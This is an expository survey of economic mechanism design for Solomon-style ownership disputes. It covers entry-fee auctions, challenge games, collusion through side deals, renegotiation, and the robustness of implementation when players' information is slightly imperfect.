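In the longer game, the claimants have a fixed order, and all except the first begin by naming a fee. The smallest fee named applies after a challenge, so a claimant who thinks the fee is too high can lower it. If the smallest is zero, the first claimant gets the prize at once. Otherwise the claimants take turns saying "mine" or "not mine". When one says "mine", those after her decide in turn whether to challenge, and the first to do so pays the fee and bids against her under the rules already described. If nobody has claimed the prize before the last claimant's turn, she gets it.

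The first counterexample has three claimants, each with a higher valuation than the one before, say 20, 50 and 100. If the second and third both name a fee of zero, the first gets the prize, although she values it least. This is an equilibrium because neither of the others can prevent it alone. If either names a positive fee, the smallest fee is still the other's zero.

The second counterexample is more serious and depends on a tie. The last two of four claimants share the highest valuation, and the first values the prize more than the second does. Suppose the valuations are 50, 20, 100 and 100, and the second, third and fourth claimants all name a fee of 120. The first says "mine", and nobody challenges her because the fee is more than the prize is worth to anyone.

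Lowering the fee to 10 would let the third claimant afford a challenge, and the first claimant would then drop out. But this would leave the third and fourth claimants facing each other with equal valuations. If they bid against each other, the third could bid 0 and lose, or bid 100 and win when the fourth gives way. The third gains nothing in either case, so both are equilibria of the bidding. If the fourth expects a bid of 0, she will challenge any claim by the third, so the third won't make one. If the fourth expects a bid of 100, she won't challenge, and the third gets the prize.

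Neither the third claimant nor the fourth has a reason to lower the fee if she expects the other to benefit. Both can expect this at once, because each expectation is about what would happen after a different claimant's decision. The fee stays at 120, and a claimant who values the prize at 50 keeps it from two who value it at 100. Bag and Sabourian note that both counterexamples work whether the claimants name their fees simultaneously or in turn.

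Their repair makes three changes. Everyone, including the first claimant, now names a fee in turn. Second, the judge ignores zeros when he looks for the smallest fee, unless everyone has named zero. This resolves the first counterexample, because the third claimant can now cause a contest by naming any positive sum. Third, the winner of a bidding contest must pay the fee she named as well as the fee for the challenge. If she named zero, she pays the largest fee the rules allow.

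The last change breaks the tie. Suppose the other claimants have all named 120 and the fourth names 2, which lowers the fee for a challenge to 2. Before that fee, winning a contest would be worth 100 − 2 = 98 to the fourth claimant and 100 − 120 = −20 to the third. The fourth can therefore be sure of winning, and even if she had to challenge somebody, she would keep 98 − 2 = 96, so she has reason to lower the fee. If the third claimant had named 5, the fourth could still win by naming 2, because she names her fee later.

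Bag and Sabourian proved that in every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repaired game, the prize goes to a claimant with the highest valuation, and nobody pays anything. If several claimants tie, the last in the order gets it, so a judge who prefers one of the tied claimants can put that claimant last. The judge can also distribute several identical prizes by repeating the game and removing the winner after each round.

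### Willingness to pay and rightful ownership

All these games find the claimant who would pay the most, which is sometimes close to what the judge wants to know. Bag and Sabourian suggest using their game for research grants and commercial licences, where a high valuation may be a sign that the applicant will make good use of the award. But in a dispute over ownership, the judge wants to know what happened in the past, such as who bought the painting or who gave birth to the child.

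Artemov objects that the impostor may want the baby as much as the mother does, and in that case the two-claimant game fails. If both women value him at 100, the bidding has the same two equilibria as the contest between the third and fourth claimants above. Which woman gets the child then depends on who moves first and what they expect of each other, and his parentage has no effect. Ernst (2019) makes a related point in a sermon on the biblical judgment. The true mother could have been hard-hearted and the false one humane, and Solomon would then have identified the woman who cared for the child and wrongly concluded that she bore him.

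Guha offers a different interpretation, which she regards as complementary to the earlier work. In her reading, the impostor is spiteful, as in Serrano's table of rankings. The impostor wants to deprive her rival and may place no value on the child himself. Let V be the object's value to the owner, v the value of the object itself to the impostor, and κ the value the impostor places on keeping it from the owner. In a second-price auction, the impostor bids v + κ, so she wins if κ is greater than V − v. For example, if the painting itself is worth 50 to her and depriving the owner is worth another 60, she bids 110, beats the owner's bid of 100 and takes the painting.

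Glazer and Ma's game fails for the same reason. One of the two claimants always ends up with the painting, so spite raises the impostor's valuation from 50 to 110 and makes her the higher-value claimant. If the owner said "mine", the impostor would challenge and win with a bid of 0. The owner therefore says "not mine", and the impostor gets the painting free, whereas she would have paid 100 in the auction.

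An owner may also be unable to pay what the object is worth to her. Suppose the painting is worth 100 to the owner and 50 to the impostor, as before, but the owner can raise only 40. If the owner moves first and the impostor challenges, the owner has 30 left after the fee. The impostor can match a bid of 30 and still gain 50 − 30 − 10 = 10, so the impostor will challenge, and the owner does better to give up the painting at the start. Moving second doesn't help the owner, because the impostor can then win by bidding slightly more than 30. In equilibrium, the owner loses her painting and nobody pays anything.

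## Mechanisms for claimants who know less, and the danger of side deals, 1999 to 2011

In Glazer and Ma's game, the owner keeps her painting by bidding exactly what it is worth to the impostor, so she has to know that figure. Claimants often know which of them has the better claim without knowing what the other would pay. Between 1999 and 2011, economists designed several games for claimants in this position. They also found that some of these games let the two claimants profit from a private deal.

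### What the claimants know

Suppose again that a painting is worth 100 to its owner and 50 to an impostor. Each claimant now knows her own valuation and whether it is the higher one, but not the other's valuation. Perry and Reny assume it is common knowledge that the claimant who values the object most knows that she does.

This is closer to the biblical dispute. Both women know who the mother is, so if they assume that a mother values her child more, they also know whose valuation is higher. But the designs still identify the owner by her willingness to pay, and unlike Bag and Sabourian's repaired game, they cannot handle ties.

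Predicting an equilibrium is harder in this setting. A claimant's best move may depend on the probability she assigns to each of her rival's possible valuations, and on what she thinks her rival believes about her. Most of the new designs therefore rely on eliminating dominated strategies. A strategy is *weakly dominated* if the claimant has another that never does worse, whatever her rival does, and sometimes does better. It is *strictly dominated* if the other strategy always does better. The analyst deletes the dominated strategies, then deletes any that are dominated in the smaller game, and repeats this until no dominated strategies remain. The mechanism works if every surviving combination of strategies gives the right outcome.

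A claimant can reject a dominated strategy without estimating any probabilities. In a second-price auction, for example, a bidder can see that any bid other than her true valuation is weakly dominated without knowing anything about her rival. Eliminating dominated strategies can also exclude implausible equilibria. In an early paper, *Unique Implementation of the King Solomon Dilemma*, Yang constructed a class of "unreasonable" equilibria that give undesired outcomes and used them to justify successive elimination instead.

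Each further round requires more trust between the claimants. In the second round, a claimant must trust her rival not to play a dominated strategy, and in the third, she must also trust that her rival trusts her not to play one.

### Mihara's entry fee

The simplest of these games came last. Mihara (2011), in *The second-price auction solves King Solomon's dilemma*, added an entry fee and a chance to stay out to an ordinary auction:

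1. Each claimant decides whether to enter, without seeing the other's decision. If only one enters, she gets the painting free. If neither does, nobody gets it.
2. If both enter, each pays the judge a fee, here 20, and they bid in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the lower bid.

If both enter and bid their true valuations, the owner gets 100 − 50 − 20 = 30 and the impostor gets −20. The table lists all the payoffs, with the owner's first.

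| | Impostor enters | Impostor stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner enters** | 30, −20 | 100, 0 |
| **Owner stays out** | 0, 50 | 0, 0 |

The first round of elimination removes every plan to enter and then bid something other than one's true valuation. The fee doesn't depend on the bids, so the usual argument for truthful bidding still holds.

The second round removes the owner's option of staying out, because entering is better for her whatever the impostor does. She doesn't know that the impostor's valuation is 50, but everyone knows that the two valuations differ by more than 20. If the impostor enters, she can therefore expect to win the auction at a price below 80 and still gain after paying the fee. If the impostor stays out, she gets the painting free.

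In the third round, the impostor realises that the owner will enter and outbid her. Entering would cost her 20, so she stays out. The owner gets the painting free, and no auction takes place.

Only the impostor has to predict what the other claimant will do. If she enters, she gains 50 if the owner stays out and loses 20 if the owner enters too. She is therefore better off staying out only if she thinks the owner is more than about 71% likely to enter.

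The argument also depends on the order in which strategies are eliminated. Mihara shows that it can fail if the first round removes only the owner's dominated strategies. The impostor then expects to lose any auction, so she has no reason to prefer a bid of 50 to one of 70. The owner can no longer rule out inflated bids, so she can't be sure she will gain by entering.

A spiteful impostor might inflate her bid. If she entered and bid 99, she would lose 20, but the owner would get 100 − 99 − 20 = −19. However, an impostor who doesn't know the owner's valuation risks winning and having to pay far more than the painting is worth to her.

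### Why the judge must know something about the gap

The fee has to be small enough for the owner to gain even if the impostor enters. Suppose the judge set it at 60, although the valuations are only 50 apart. If both claimants entered, the owner would get 100 − 50 − 60 = −10, so an owner who expected the impostor to enter would stay out. The game would have two equilibria, one in which only the owner enters and another in which only the impostor enters and the painting goes to the wrong claimant.

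Abolishing the fee doesn't work either, because it would bring back the ordinary second-price auction, in which the owner pays 50 for her own painting.

The judge therefore needs a positive fee that he knows is no larger than the gap. For example, he might know that the painting is worth at least 80 to its owner, whoever she is, and at most 60 to anyone else, so the gap is at least 20. As in Glazer and Ma's game, a smaller fee also works in theory but deters the impostor less. With a fee of 1, she would stay out only if she thought the owner was more than 98% likely to enter. A judge who knows only that the gap is at least 1 cannot safely charge more than 1.

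If both claimants enter, the result is an ordinary auction with a fee. Mihara thinks this makes the mechanism a good compromise where an auction would be acceptable but some stigma has prevented one, as with parking spaces on a university campus. The same design can allocate k identical objects. An auction then takes place only if more than k people enter, and the winners pay the highest losing bid.

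### Three other designs

Perry and Reny's 1999 mechanism doesn't require the judge to know anything about the gap. Qin and Yang describe it as a second-price auction in which the loser also pays and the winner may withdraw for free after the bidding. Since both claimants pay the lower bid, the owner gets the object free only if the impostor bids nothing. The rules are simple, but the claimants must reason through four rounds of elimination. The mechanism also requires that neither claimant rule out the other's true valuation, and that the impostor believe the owner's valuation has an upper limit.

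Olszewski (2003), in *A simple and general solution to King Solomon's problem*, reduced the four rounds to two by having the judge offer money. Each claimant says "mine" or "hers" without hearing the other's answer. If only one says "mine", she gets the painting. If both say "mine", nobody gets it. If both say "hers", they bid in a second-price auction, then each pays a fee of 20 and receives from the judge an amount equal to the other's bid.

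With truthful bids, the owner gets 100 − 50 − 20 + 50 = 80 from this auction. The impostor loses the auction but also gets 80, because she receives the owner's bid of 100 and pays the fee.

| | Impostor says "hers" | Impostor says "mine" |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner says "mine"** | 100, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Owner says "hers"** | 80, 80 | 0, 50 |

If the impostor says "hers", the owner prefers 100 to 80, so she says "mine". If the owner says "hers", the impostor prefers 80 to 50, so she says "hers" too. If either claimant says "mine", the other gets nothing, whatever she answers. So telling the truth is never worse for either claimant.

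Neither claimant has to predict what the other will say, which is an advantage over Mihara's game. But an impostor who is sure the owner will say "mine" loses nothing by also saying "mine", and then nobody gets the painting. In Mihara's game, the same impostor would lose 20 by entering.

This version also requires the judge to know a lower bound on the gap, because the impostor says "hers" only if 100 minus the fee is more than 50. Another version by Olszewski, which Bag and Sabourian extend to several prizes, replaces the fee with a random price. When both say "hers", the higher bidder gets the painting only if her bid is above the random price, and she pays that price or her rival's bid, whichever is larger. The judge also pays each claimant the other's bid. The impostor therefore receives the owner's bid of 100, which is more than the painting is worth to her, however small the gap. The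 owner's net gain is 100 if the random price is below 50 and less if it is higher, so on average she does better to say "mine". The judge must draw the price from a range with no upper limit, which Qin and Yang regard as a complication.

Their own solution is a fee that adjusts to the gap between the claimants' valuations. If both claim the painting, each bids and guesses the other's bid, then pays a fixed fraction of the error in her guess, say 20%. If the owner values the painting at 100 and the other claimant bids 50, the gap is 50. Even if the owner guessed 100, her fee would be 20% of that gap, or 10. Winning the auction gains her the whole 50, so entering is worthwhile whatever the gap is.

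The impostor expects to lose the auction and pay a fee for guessing the owner's valuation wrong. If she thinks the valuation is equally likely to be 100 or 120, her guess will be off by at least 10 on average, and her fee will average at least 2. But if she knows the valuation is 100, she can guess correctly and enter at no cost.

To prevent this, a lottery selects one claimant to pay a more complicated fee. Part of it depends on how far her guess of her rival's bid is from the actual bid, and part on how far that guess exceeds her rival's guess of her own bid. The owner knows that the impostor's valuation is below 100, so she will guess a lower bid, say 50. If the impostor guesses 100, she pays for exceeding the owner's guess, and if she guesses less, she pays for missing the owner's bid. If the two parts have equal weight, her lowest possible fee is 5. Mihara objects that the main attraction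 of a second-price auction is lost, because bidders now have to guess what the others will bid.

All these games have two stages. The table shows their other differences.

| Mechanism | Rounds of elimination | Must the judge know a lower bound on the gap? | Might the judge have to pay the claimants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and Reny | Four weak | No | No |
| Olszewski, fixed fee | Two weak | Yes | Yes |
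| Olszewski, random price | Two weak | No | Yes |
| Qin and Yang | One weak, then up to four strict | No | No |
| Mihara | One weak, then up to two strict | Yes | No |

### Bribes between claimants

The analysis so far assumes that each claimant acts alone. Two claimants who can communicate, whether people or AI models, may do better by agreeing on what to say, and a judge who offers money gives them a reason to try.

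In a slide presentation, Mihara gives an example based on Olszewski's game with a fixed fee of 20. If the claimants act alone, the owner gets 100 and the impostor gets 0. Suppose they instead agree to say "hers" and hold the auction, where the impostor bids 0 and pays the owner a bribe of 1,000 to bid 2,000. The owner gets the painting at a price of 0, so her payoff is 100 − 20 + 1,000 = 1,080. The judge pays the impostor the amount of the owner's bid, so the impostor's payoff is 2,000 − 20 − 1,000 = 980. The judge collects 40 in fees and pays out 2,000.

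A limit on bids wouldn't prevent such deals. If both claimants say "hers" and bid truthfully, each gets 80. A bribe of 30 from the impostor then raises the owner's payoff to 110 and leaves the impostor with 50. Both do better than they would without the deal, and the judge loses 60. He could avoid the loss by setting the fee to at least half the owner's valuation. But the fee must also be smaller than the gap between the two valuations, and Mihara shows that both conditions can hold only if the owner values the object more than twice as much as the impostor does.

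These deals require the claimants to keep their promises. If the owner took the 1,000 in advance, she could then say "mine" and end up with 1,100 instead of 1,080. If payment were due afterwards, the impostor would have no reason to pay once the judge had given her the money. Mihara's definition of a successful bribe assumes that the claimants can overcome this problem.

Mihara proved that no pair of claimants can profit from a side deal under his own mechanism if all valuations are positive and the judge doesn't accept negative bids. A bribe moves money between the claimants without adding to their total, so both can gain only if their combined payoff rises. In the painting example, that total is 100 when they act alone, and no agreement can raise it. The total is 100 if they agree that only the owner will enter, 50 if only the impostor enters, and 0 if neither does. If both enter, the painting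 is worth at most 100 to whoever wins it, and they pay 40 in fees, so the total is at most 60.

If the judge allowed negative bids, the proof would fail. The impostor could bid −500, and the judge would then have to pay the owner 500 for taking the painting.

Qin and Yang also avoid paying the claimants, who therefore have no reason to make a deal before the game starts. However, two claimants who had already entered the auction would gain by agreeing to keep the bids low. In Mihara's game, too, an impostor who had entered could save the owner 50 by bidding 0, and the two could share the saving. But the fees would already have cost them 40, so together they would still end up with less than 100.

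### Threats that the parties can bargain away

The parties can also make a deal after the game has ended, which Maskin and Moore call renegotiation. One example is the private sale that could spoil the buyer and seller's counter-offer contract.

In their simplest example, the judge wants outcome a in one state and b in another, and lets one party choose between them. That party prefers a in the first state and b in the second, so this works. But in the first state, both parties prefer a third outcome, c, to b, and the party choosing likes c even more than a. If she expects the two parties to replace b with c, she will choose b in that state too, and no other mechanism would work either. If they would replace b with a instead, the original mechanism still works. The judge therefore needs to know what bargain the parties would reach.

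In Maskin and Moore's main example, a seller can spend money on improving an item before she sells it, but a court can't observe whether she has. Suppose the improvement costs her 3 and raises the item's value to the buyer from 10 to 14, while the item is worth nothing to her. A contract might set the price just below 14 and let the buyer refuse. If the parties kept to the contract, he would buy only an improved item, so she would improve it.

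But a buyer who refuses an improved item can offer to buy it for less afterward. If the two always split the gain from a sale equally, he pays 7 for an improved item and 5 for an unimproved one. The improvement then earns the seller only 2, so she doesn't make it. Maskin and Moore prove that under these conditions, if neither party minds risk, no two-party contract can raise the price by more than half of the increase in value, because the parties can undo any harsher penalty.

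A third party who keeps the fines can solve this problem. The seller says whether the value is high or low. If she says "low", the buyer pays 10. If she says "high", he either pays 14 or challenges. After a challenge, the contract cancels the sale and the buyer pays 8 to the third party. Everyone still expects a private sale to follow at half the item's value.

If the value is 14, the buyer gets 0 by agreeing and 14 − 7 − 8 = −1 by challenging, so he agrees. If it is 10, he gets −4 by agreeing to a false report and 10 − 5 − 8 = −3 by challenging, so he challenges. The seller would then get 5 from the private sale, less than the 10 she would earn by telling the truth. If she received the fine herself, she would get 5 + 8 = 13 by lying, so the contract would fail.

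The third party doesn't need to know the item's value, but one of the other two might make a secret deal with him. Maskin and Moore say economists disagree about whether a contract can prevent this. They also suggest replacing the fine with a payment of random size between the buyer and the seller. This punishes both if they dislike risk, and they have no time to renegotiate if a machine draws the amount immediately. Maskin and Moore disagree with each other about whether this would be practical.

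In the painting dispute, the judge already acts as the third party by keeping the entry fees, but this doesn't protect him against a resale. Suppose both claimants expect that if the impostor gets the painting, she will sell it to the owner for 75. Winning the auction is then worth 75 to the impostor, and the owner won't bid more than 75 because she can buy the painting for that much if she loses, so the auction no longer favours her. If both enter Mihara's game and bid 75, the owner ends up with 100 − 75 − 20 = 5. If the owner stays out and buys the painting from the impostor, she ends up with 100 − 75 = 25. An owner who expects the impostor to enter will therefore stay out, unless the judge can prevent the sale.

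## What happens when common knowledge is slightly imperfect, 2003 to 2012

The mechanisms described so far assume that the claimants have common knowledge of which of them is in the right. Real claimants make mistakes. A seller may misjudge an item's quality, and even if she judges it correctly, she can't be sure that the buyer has too. Economists model this doubt as an *information perturbation*. Each claimant sees a signal about the state, and the signal has a small chance of being wrong.

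Between 2003 and 2012, economists showed that rare errors can do much more harm than an occasional wrong decision. A claimant who might be wrong can learn from her rival's moves, and what she learns can change how she responds to a lie.

### A dominated move that stops being dominated

Several mechanisms for Solomon's problem rely on players avoiding weakly dominated strategies. If they do, and the state is common knowledge, a judge can implement almost any rule. Chung and Ely (2003), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, asked which rules the judge can still implement if the players have the slightest doubt about the state.

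Their opening example has two players, two states and three outcomes, a, b and c. Player 1 ranks c first, a second and b last in both states. Player 2 always ranks a first, but prefers b to c in state 1 and c to b in state 2. The judge wants a in state 1 and c in state 2. This rule is not monotonic, because the judge switches from a to c even though a falls in nobody's ranking between state 1 and state 2. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, and player 2 simultaneously chooses Left or Right.

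| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | a | a |
| **Bottom** | b | c |

In state 1, the only Nash equilibrium is Top and Left, which gives outcome a. State 2 has two equilibria. Bottom and Right gives outcome c, as the judge wants, but Top and Left still gives a. In state 2, Left is weakly dominated for player 2, because choosing it over Right makes no difference if player 1 chooses Top and leads to a worse result if player 1 chooses Bottom. Excluding Left leaves only the equilibrium that gives c.

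Now suppose player 2 sees a signal for state 2 but thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the state is 1. Player 1 may be better informed, and might choose Bottom only when the state is 1. Left is then player 2's best choice, because his choice matters only in state 1, where he prefers b to c. So Left is no longer dominated, and the judge can't rule out the equilibrium that gives a in state 2.

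Chung and Ely proved that no other mechanism avoids the problem. They assumed that players are indifferent only between outcomes that affect them in the same way. If the judge wants every undominated equilibrium to give the right outcome, even when the players are slightly unsure of the state, he can implement only monotonic rules. With three or more players, slightly strengthened versions of Maskin's conditions are sufficient for a rule to be implemented in this way.

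### A buyer and seller who can misread the quality

Two working papers from 2009 raised the same problem for games in which people move in turn. In *Subgame Perfect Implementation with Almost Perfect Information and the Hold-Up Problem*, Aghion, Fudenberg and Holden studied Moore and Repullo's mechanisms. In *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, Kunimoto and Tercieux extended Chung and Ely's theorem to subgame-perfect equilibrium. The five economists then combined their work in the 2012 paper that contains the buyer and seller's contract.

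Under that contract, the buyer pays 14 if he says "high". If he says "low", he pays 10 unless the seller challenges him, in which case he pays a fine of 9 and may buy the item for 6. Aghion and colleagues suppose that the buyer and seller each see a signal of the item's quality, and that the buyer's is much more reliable. The table shows how often each combination of signals would occur among 10,000 items of each quality if the seller misread about one item in 100 and the buyer one in 10,000.

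| Signals | Worth 14 | Worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both see "high" | 9,899 | 0.5 |
| Buyer "high", seller "low" | 100 | 0.5 |
| Buyer "low", seller "high" | 0.5 | 100 |
| Both see "low" | 0.5 | 9,899 |

Suppose the buyer always reports what he saw. A seller who saw "high" and hears "low" concludes that the buyer saw "low". If the two qualities are equally common, the item is then 99.5% likely to be worth only 10 (third row), so she trusts his report over her own signal. She doesn't challenge, because he would probably refuse the counter-offer, leaving her with about −4 instead of 10.

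But a buyer who saw "high" can work this out too. If he says "low", the seller will believe him, and the buyer will pay 10 for an item worth 14. So the buyer can't always be truthful in equilibrium, because the seller would then stop checking his reports and the buyer would gain by lying.

The parties can avoid this contradiction by randomising. In one equilibrium, a buyer who saw "low" always says so, while a buyer who saw "high" lies about 2.8% of the time. When a seller who saw "high" hears "low", she thinks there is about a 74% chance that he is lying. At that probability, challenging and accepting are equally good for her. She challenges often enough that a lie has an 80% chance of being challenged, which makes lying and telling the truth equally good for a buyer who saw "high".

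If the errors become ten times rarer, so do the lies. As the noise vanishes, the buyer is almost always honest, and the contract almost always gives the right price. But the seller still lets about a fifth of the lies pass, whereas without noise she would challenge them all. Aghion and colleagues prove that no equilibrium under this noise approaches the original strategies, in which the buyer reports what he saw and the seller challenges whenever her signal contradicts him. If play came close to those strategies, a buyer who saw "high" would expect about −1 from lying and 0 from honesty, so he would never lie, and the seller would again have no reason to challenge. They acknowledge that mixed strategies that include some lying may still produce the right outcomes, as they do here.

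Truth-telling can also break down when both signals are equally reliable. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues analysed this case in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, then tested a similar contract in the laboratory. Their item is worth 70 or 20, and the counter-offer after a report of "low" is 25. Suppose a buyer sees "low" and reports it honestly, but the seller challenges him. If he thinks she challenges only when she saw "high", he concludes that one of them is wrong, with equal probability. The item is then worth 45 to him on average, which is more than 25, so he takes the counter-offer. The seller can therefore profit by challenging honest reports. In the equilibrium they consider most plausible, buyers tell the truth but sellers sometimes challenge them.

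### The buyer who always says "low"

A different pattern of errors gives the buyer and seller's contract a much worse equilibrium. Suppose each mistakes a low-quality item for a high-quality one about once in 200 times, but hardly ever makes the opposite mistake. If their signals differ, the item is more than 99% likely to be worth 10.

In this equilibrium, the buyer says "low" whatever he saw, and the seller never challenges. If she did, he would conclude that she had seen "low". Even if he had seen "high", he would then think his own signal was probably wrong and refuse the counter-offer. Challenging a lie would therefore leave her with about −2, instead of the 10 she gets by accepting it. The buyer pays 10 for every item, including those worth 14. Reducing the error rate makes no difference as long as it stays above zero.

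The buyer can treat a challenge as evidence that his report was correct, odd as that may seem, because he never expected a challenge and so can't infer its meaning from the seller's strategy. A common way to exclude implausible beliefs is to ask which players could have hoped to gain from an unexpected move. Aghion and colleagues show that this test doesn't rule out the buyer's belief. Whatever the seller saw, she might have challenged in the hope that the buyer would take the counter-offer, which would give her 15 instead of 10.

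### The general results

Aghion and colleagues prove separate theorems about truth-telling and about outcomes. The truth-telling theorem concerns Moore and Repullo's simple design, in which each claimant reports her own preferences and the other may challenge her. A rule is *strategy-proof* if, when a judge simply asks everyone for their preferences and applies the rule, nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others say. If a rule is not strategy-proof, arbitrarily small perturbations can leave the design with no equilibrium in which both claimants always report their own preferences truthfully. Such truth-telling can therefore withstand all small perturbations only if the rule gives people no reason to lie even without challenges.

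Even strategy-proof rules are vulnerable if truth-telling also requires the second claimant to follow her own signal when deciding whether to challenge. For any rule that the design implements under common knowledge, some arbitrarily small perturbations leave no equilibrium close to full truth-telling, even if the claimants can randomise. When the first claimant is almost always honest about his own preferences, the second does better to believe him than to follow her own, less accurate signal.

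The theorem about outcomes covers any sequential mechanism, including those with simultaneous moves at some stages. It uses *sequential equilibrium*, which extends subgame perfection to players who are unsure of the facts. Each move must be the best one given the player's beliefs, and beliefs after an unexpected move must be consistent with somebody having made a small mistake. Suppose a mechanism fully implements a non-monotonic rule in subgame-perfect equilibrium when the state is common knowledge. Then there are arbitrarily small perturbations under which it also has a sequential equilibrium whose outcome, in some state, does not approach the one the judge wants as the noise vanishes. The basic theorem assumes a finite number of states and messages, and an extension covers games in which players name whole numbers.

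The proof begins with Maskin's argument. If a rule is not monotonic, there are two states, θ and θ′, such that the strategies producing the outcome the judge wants in θ are also a Nash equilibrium in θ′, where the judge wants a different outcome. Under common knowledge, subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium because it relies on a threat that a player would not carry out in θ′.

A little noise can make that threat credible. Suppose that when the state is θ, there is a small chance that one player sees a signal for θ′. A player who sees that signal can't rule out θ. After an unexpected move, he may conclude that the state is θ after all and want to carry out the threat. In the buyer and seller's contract, θ is low quality and the threat is to refuse the counter-offer. Refusing would be foolish if the buyer knew that the item was worth 14, but it makes sense if the challenge convinces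 him that it is worth 10.

### Which of Solomon's disputes are affected

The biblical rule is not monotonic if the judge can only give the child to one of the women, kill him or, as in Artemov's version, kill everyone. The theorem about outcomes therefore applies to any sequential mechanism that implements the rule under common knowledge. Such a mechanism has an equilibrium with an unwanted outcome for some arbitrarily small doubt about who the mother is.

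Glazer and Ma's rule, which gives the prize free to the claimant who values it more, is different. Suppose a painting is worth 100 to Ann and 50 to Beth in state α, and the reverse in state β. The rule gives Ann the painting in α. In that state she prefers it to a payment of 75, but in β she prefers the payment, so the painting falls relative to the payment in her ranking when the state changes from α to β. In Banerjee and colleagues' terms, Ann is a whistle-blower, and getting 75 and no painting is her test allocation.

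The same reasoning works for any valuations, as long as there are no ties. If the claimant with the higher valuation changes from Ann to Beth, either Ann's valuation has fallen or Beth's has risen. So either Ann would now give up the painting for some sum she would previously have refused, or Beth would now buy it at some price she would previously have refused. The rule is therefore monotonic, and the theorem about outcomes does not apply to it. Aghion and colleagues add that when people can make payments and value money at a constant rate, any monotonic rule meets their conditions for an implementation that survives small perturbations.

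However, the prize rule is not strategy-proof, because an impostor would exaggerate if the judge asked for valuations and gave the painting free to whoever named the higher one. The theorem about truth-telling therefore does apply, and Moore and Repullo's design can lose its truthful equilibrium. The judge may be able to find a robust mechanism for this rule, but he can't assume that every mechanism for it is robust.

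The game for a judge who knows the valuations are 100 and 50 shows why. In that game, if both claimants say "mine", the second buys the painting for 75 and the first pays a fine of 10. Suppose Ann moves first and either woman might misread the state, but when their signals disagree, Beth is nearly always the owner. In one equilibrium, Ann always says "hers". If she unexpectedly said "mine", Beth would conclude that Ann had seen a signal for β and that the painting was worth 100 to Beth, so Beth would buy it. Ann would then pay the fine of 10, so she says "hers" even when the painting is her own.

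Money can also make the biblical rule monotonic if the child's death would distress a mother and an impostor to different degrees. Suppose Beth is the mother, but the women play the equilibrium that gives the child to Ann. Ann might accept a payment in return for his death that she would refuse if she were the mother, which makes her a whistle-blower. But if an impostor would be as distraught as a mother, no such payment exists.

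Adding money doesn't help the buyer and seller in this way, because their contract already uses payments and their rule is still not monotonic. The theorem about outcomes therefore applies to them in full.

### Doubt about one's own preferences

These theorems show that some small perturbation causes trouble, but not that every one does. The theorem about outcomes also doesn't establish that the good equilibrium disappears, so the claimants might still play it. This only partly reassures a judge who wants full implementation, because he doesn't know what mistakes the claimants might make or which equilibrium they will choose. But he may be able to rule out some kinds of doubt as unrealistic.

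In the bad equilibrium of the painting game, Beth must be willing to believe that she has misjudged what the painting is worth to her. If she knew it was worth 50 to her, nothing Ann did could persuade her to pay 75. Chung and Ely point out that their criticism is much weaker when people know their own preferences and are unsure only about other people's. In that case, a strategy that is dominated under common knowledge remains dominated.

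This helps Mihara's auction. Each claimant still does best to bid her true valuation, whatever she believes about the other's. Suppose the entry fee is 20 and the owner is 99% sure that she has the higher valuation. If the other claimant enters, the owner expects to gain 30 by entering if she is right and to lose the fee if she is wrong, for an average gain of about 29.5. The impostor can still expect the owner to enter, so she stays out.

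Eccles and Wegner (2016), in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, extended this defence to sequential games. They assumed that each player knows his own preferences and receives a nearly perfect signal about the other's. If a judge can implement a rule with a two-stage game under common knowledge, the judge can then still implement it when the noise is small enough, whether or not the rule is monotonic. The second player chooses what he likes best, since he learns nothing about his own preferences from the first player's move. The first player can predict this choice almost perfectly, so she also plays as she would without noise.

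Their main example is a firm that offers a worker a high or a low wage, which he can accept or refuse. A worker with a good alternative would refuse the low wage. If the worker knows how good his alternative is and the firm is nearly sure of it, the firm almost always offers the right wage. But if the firm knows and the worker is slightly unsure, there is another equilibrium in which the firm pays everyone the high wage, because a worker offered the low wage would take it as a sign that his alternative was good and refuse.

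Three-stage games like Moore and Repullo's are often less robust. Suppose the buyer knows exactly what the item is worth to him and only the seller can be mistaken. The equilibrium in which he always says "low" disappears, because a buyer who values the item at 14 would take the counter-offer. But there is now an equilibrium in which he always says "high". If he said "low", the seller would assume he was lying and challenge him, whatever she had seen. A buyer who values the item at 10 would then refuse the counter-offer and lose 4. He also loses 4 by saying "high" and paying 14, so he has no reason to tell the truth.

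A smaller fine, such as 8.5 instead of 9, removes this equilibrium. An honest buyer who was challenged would then lose only 3.5, so he would rather say "low". A liar would still lose 0.5 if challenged. In the only equilibrium left, a buyer with an item worth 14 lies about 3% of the time if the seller misreads one item in 100 and the two qualities are equally common. This falls to about 0.3% if she misreads one in 1,000. In Eccles and Wegner's three-stage hiring game, the wrong outcome likewise becomes arbitrarily rare as the noise vanishes.

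Whether people know their own preferences depends on the dispute. Chung and Ely describe an employer who pays an employee according to how much his work will add to future profits. The employer's willingness to take risks depends on those profits, which the employee may predict better than she can because he knows how hard he worked. Two claimants to a painting may both be unsure whether it is genuine. In Solomon's case, a woman who had any doubt that the living baby was hers would also be somewhat unsure whether she would rather see it alive with her rival or dead.

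### Settling for almost the right outcome

A judge can escape some of these limits by accepting a small chance of the wrong outcome, an approach called *virtual implementation*. The judge usually does this by deliberately adding a lottery to the outcome, which can make a non-monotonic rule monotonic.

Aghion and colleagues show how this works for the buyer and seller. Suppose the contract withholds the item 1% of the time, but the buyer still pays 10 or 14. A buyer who has said "low" could buy guaranteed delivery for an extra 0.11. The missing 1% is worth 0.10 to him if the item's value is 10 and 0.14 if it is 14, so he would pay for the guarantee only if he had lied. The judge can use this offer to distinguish the two states, and the approximate rule is monotonic.

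The disadvantage of virtual implementation is that the judge must sometimes withhold the item even when everyone has told the truth. If the parties expect to trade it privately afterwards, the contract fails. Under exact Nash implementation, such bargains arise only after someone has departed from the equilibrium. Aghion and colleagues also cite Matthew Jackson's finding that virtual implementation may fail if people's preferences over lotteries depart even slightly from the standard assumption that they weigh outcomes in proportion to their probabilities.

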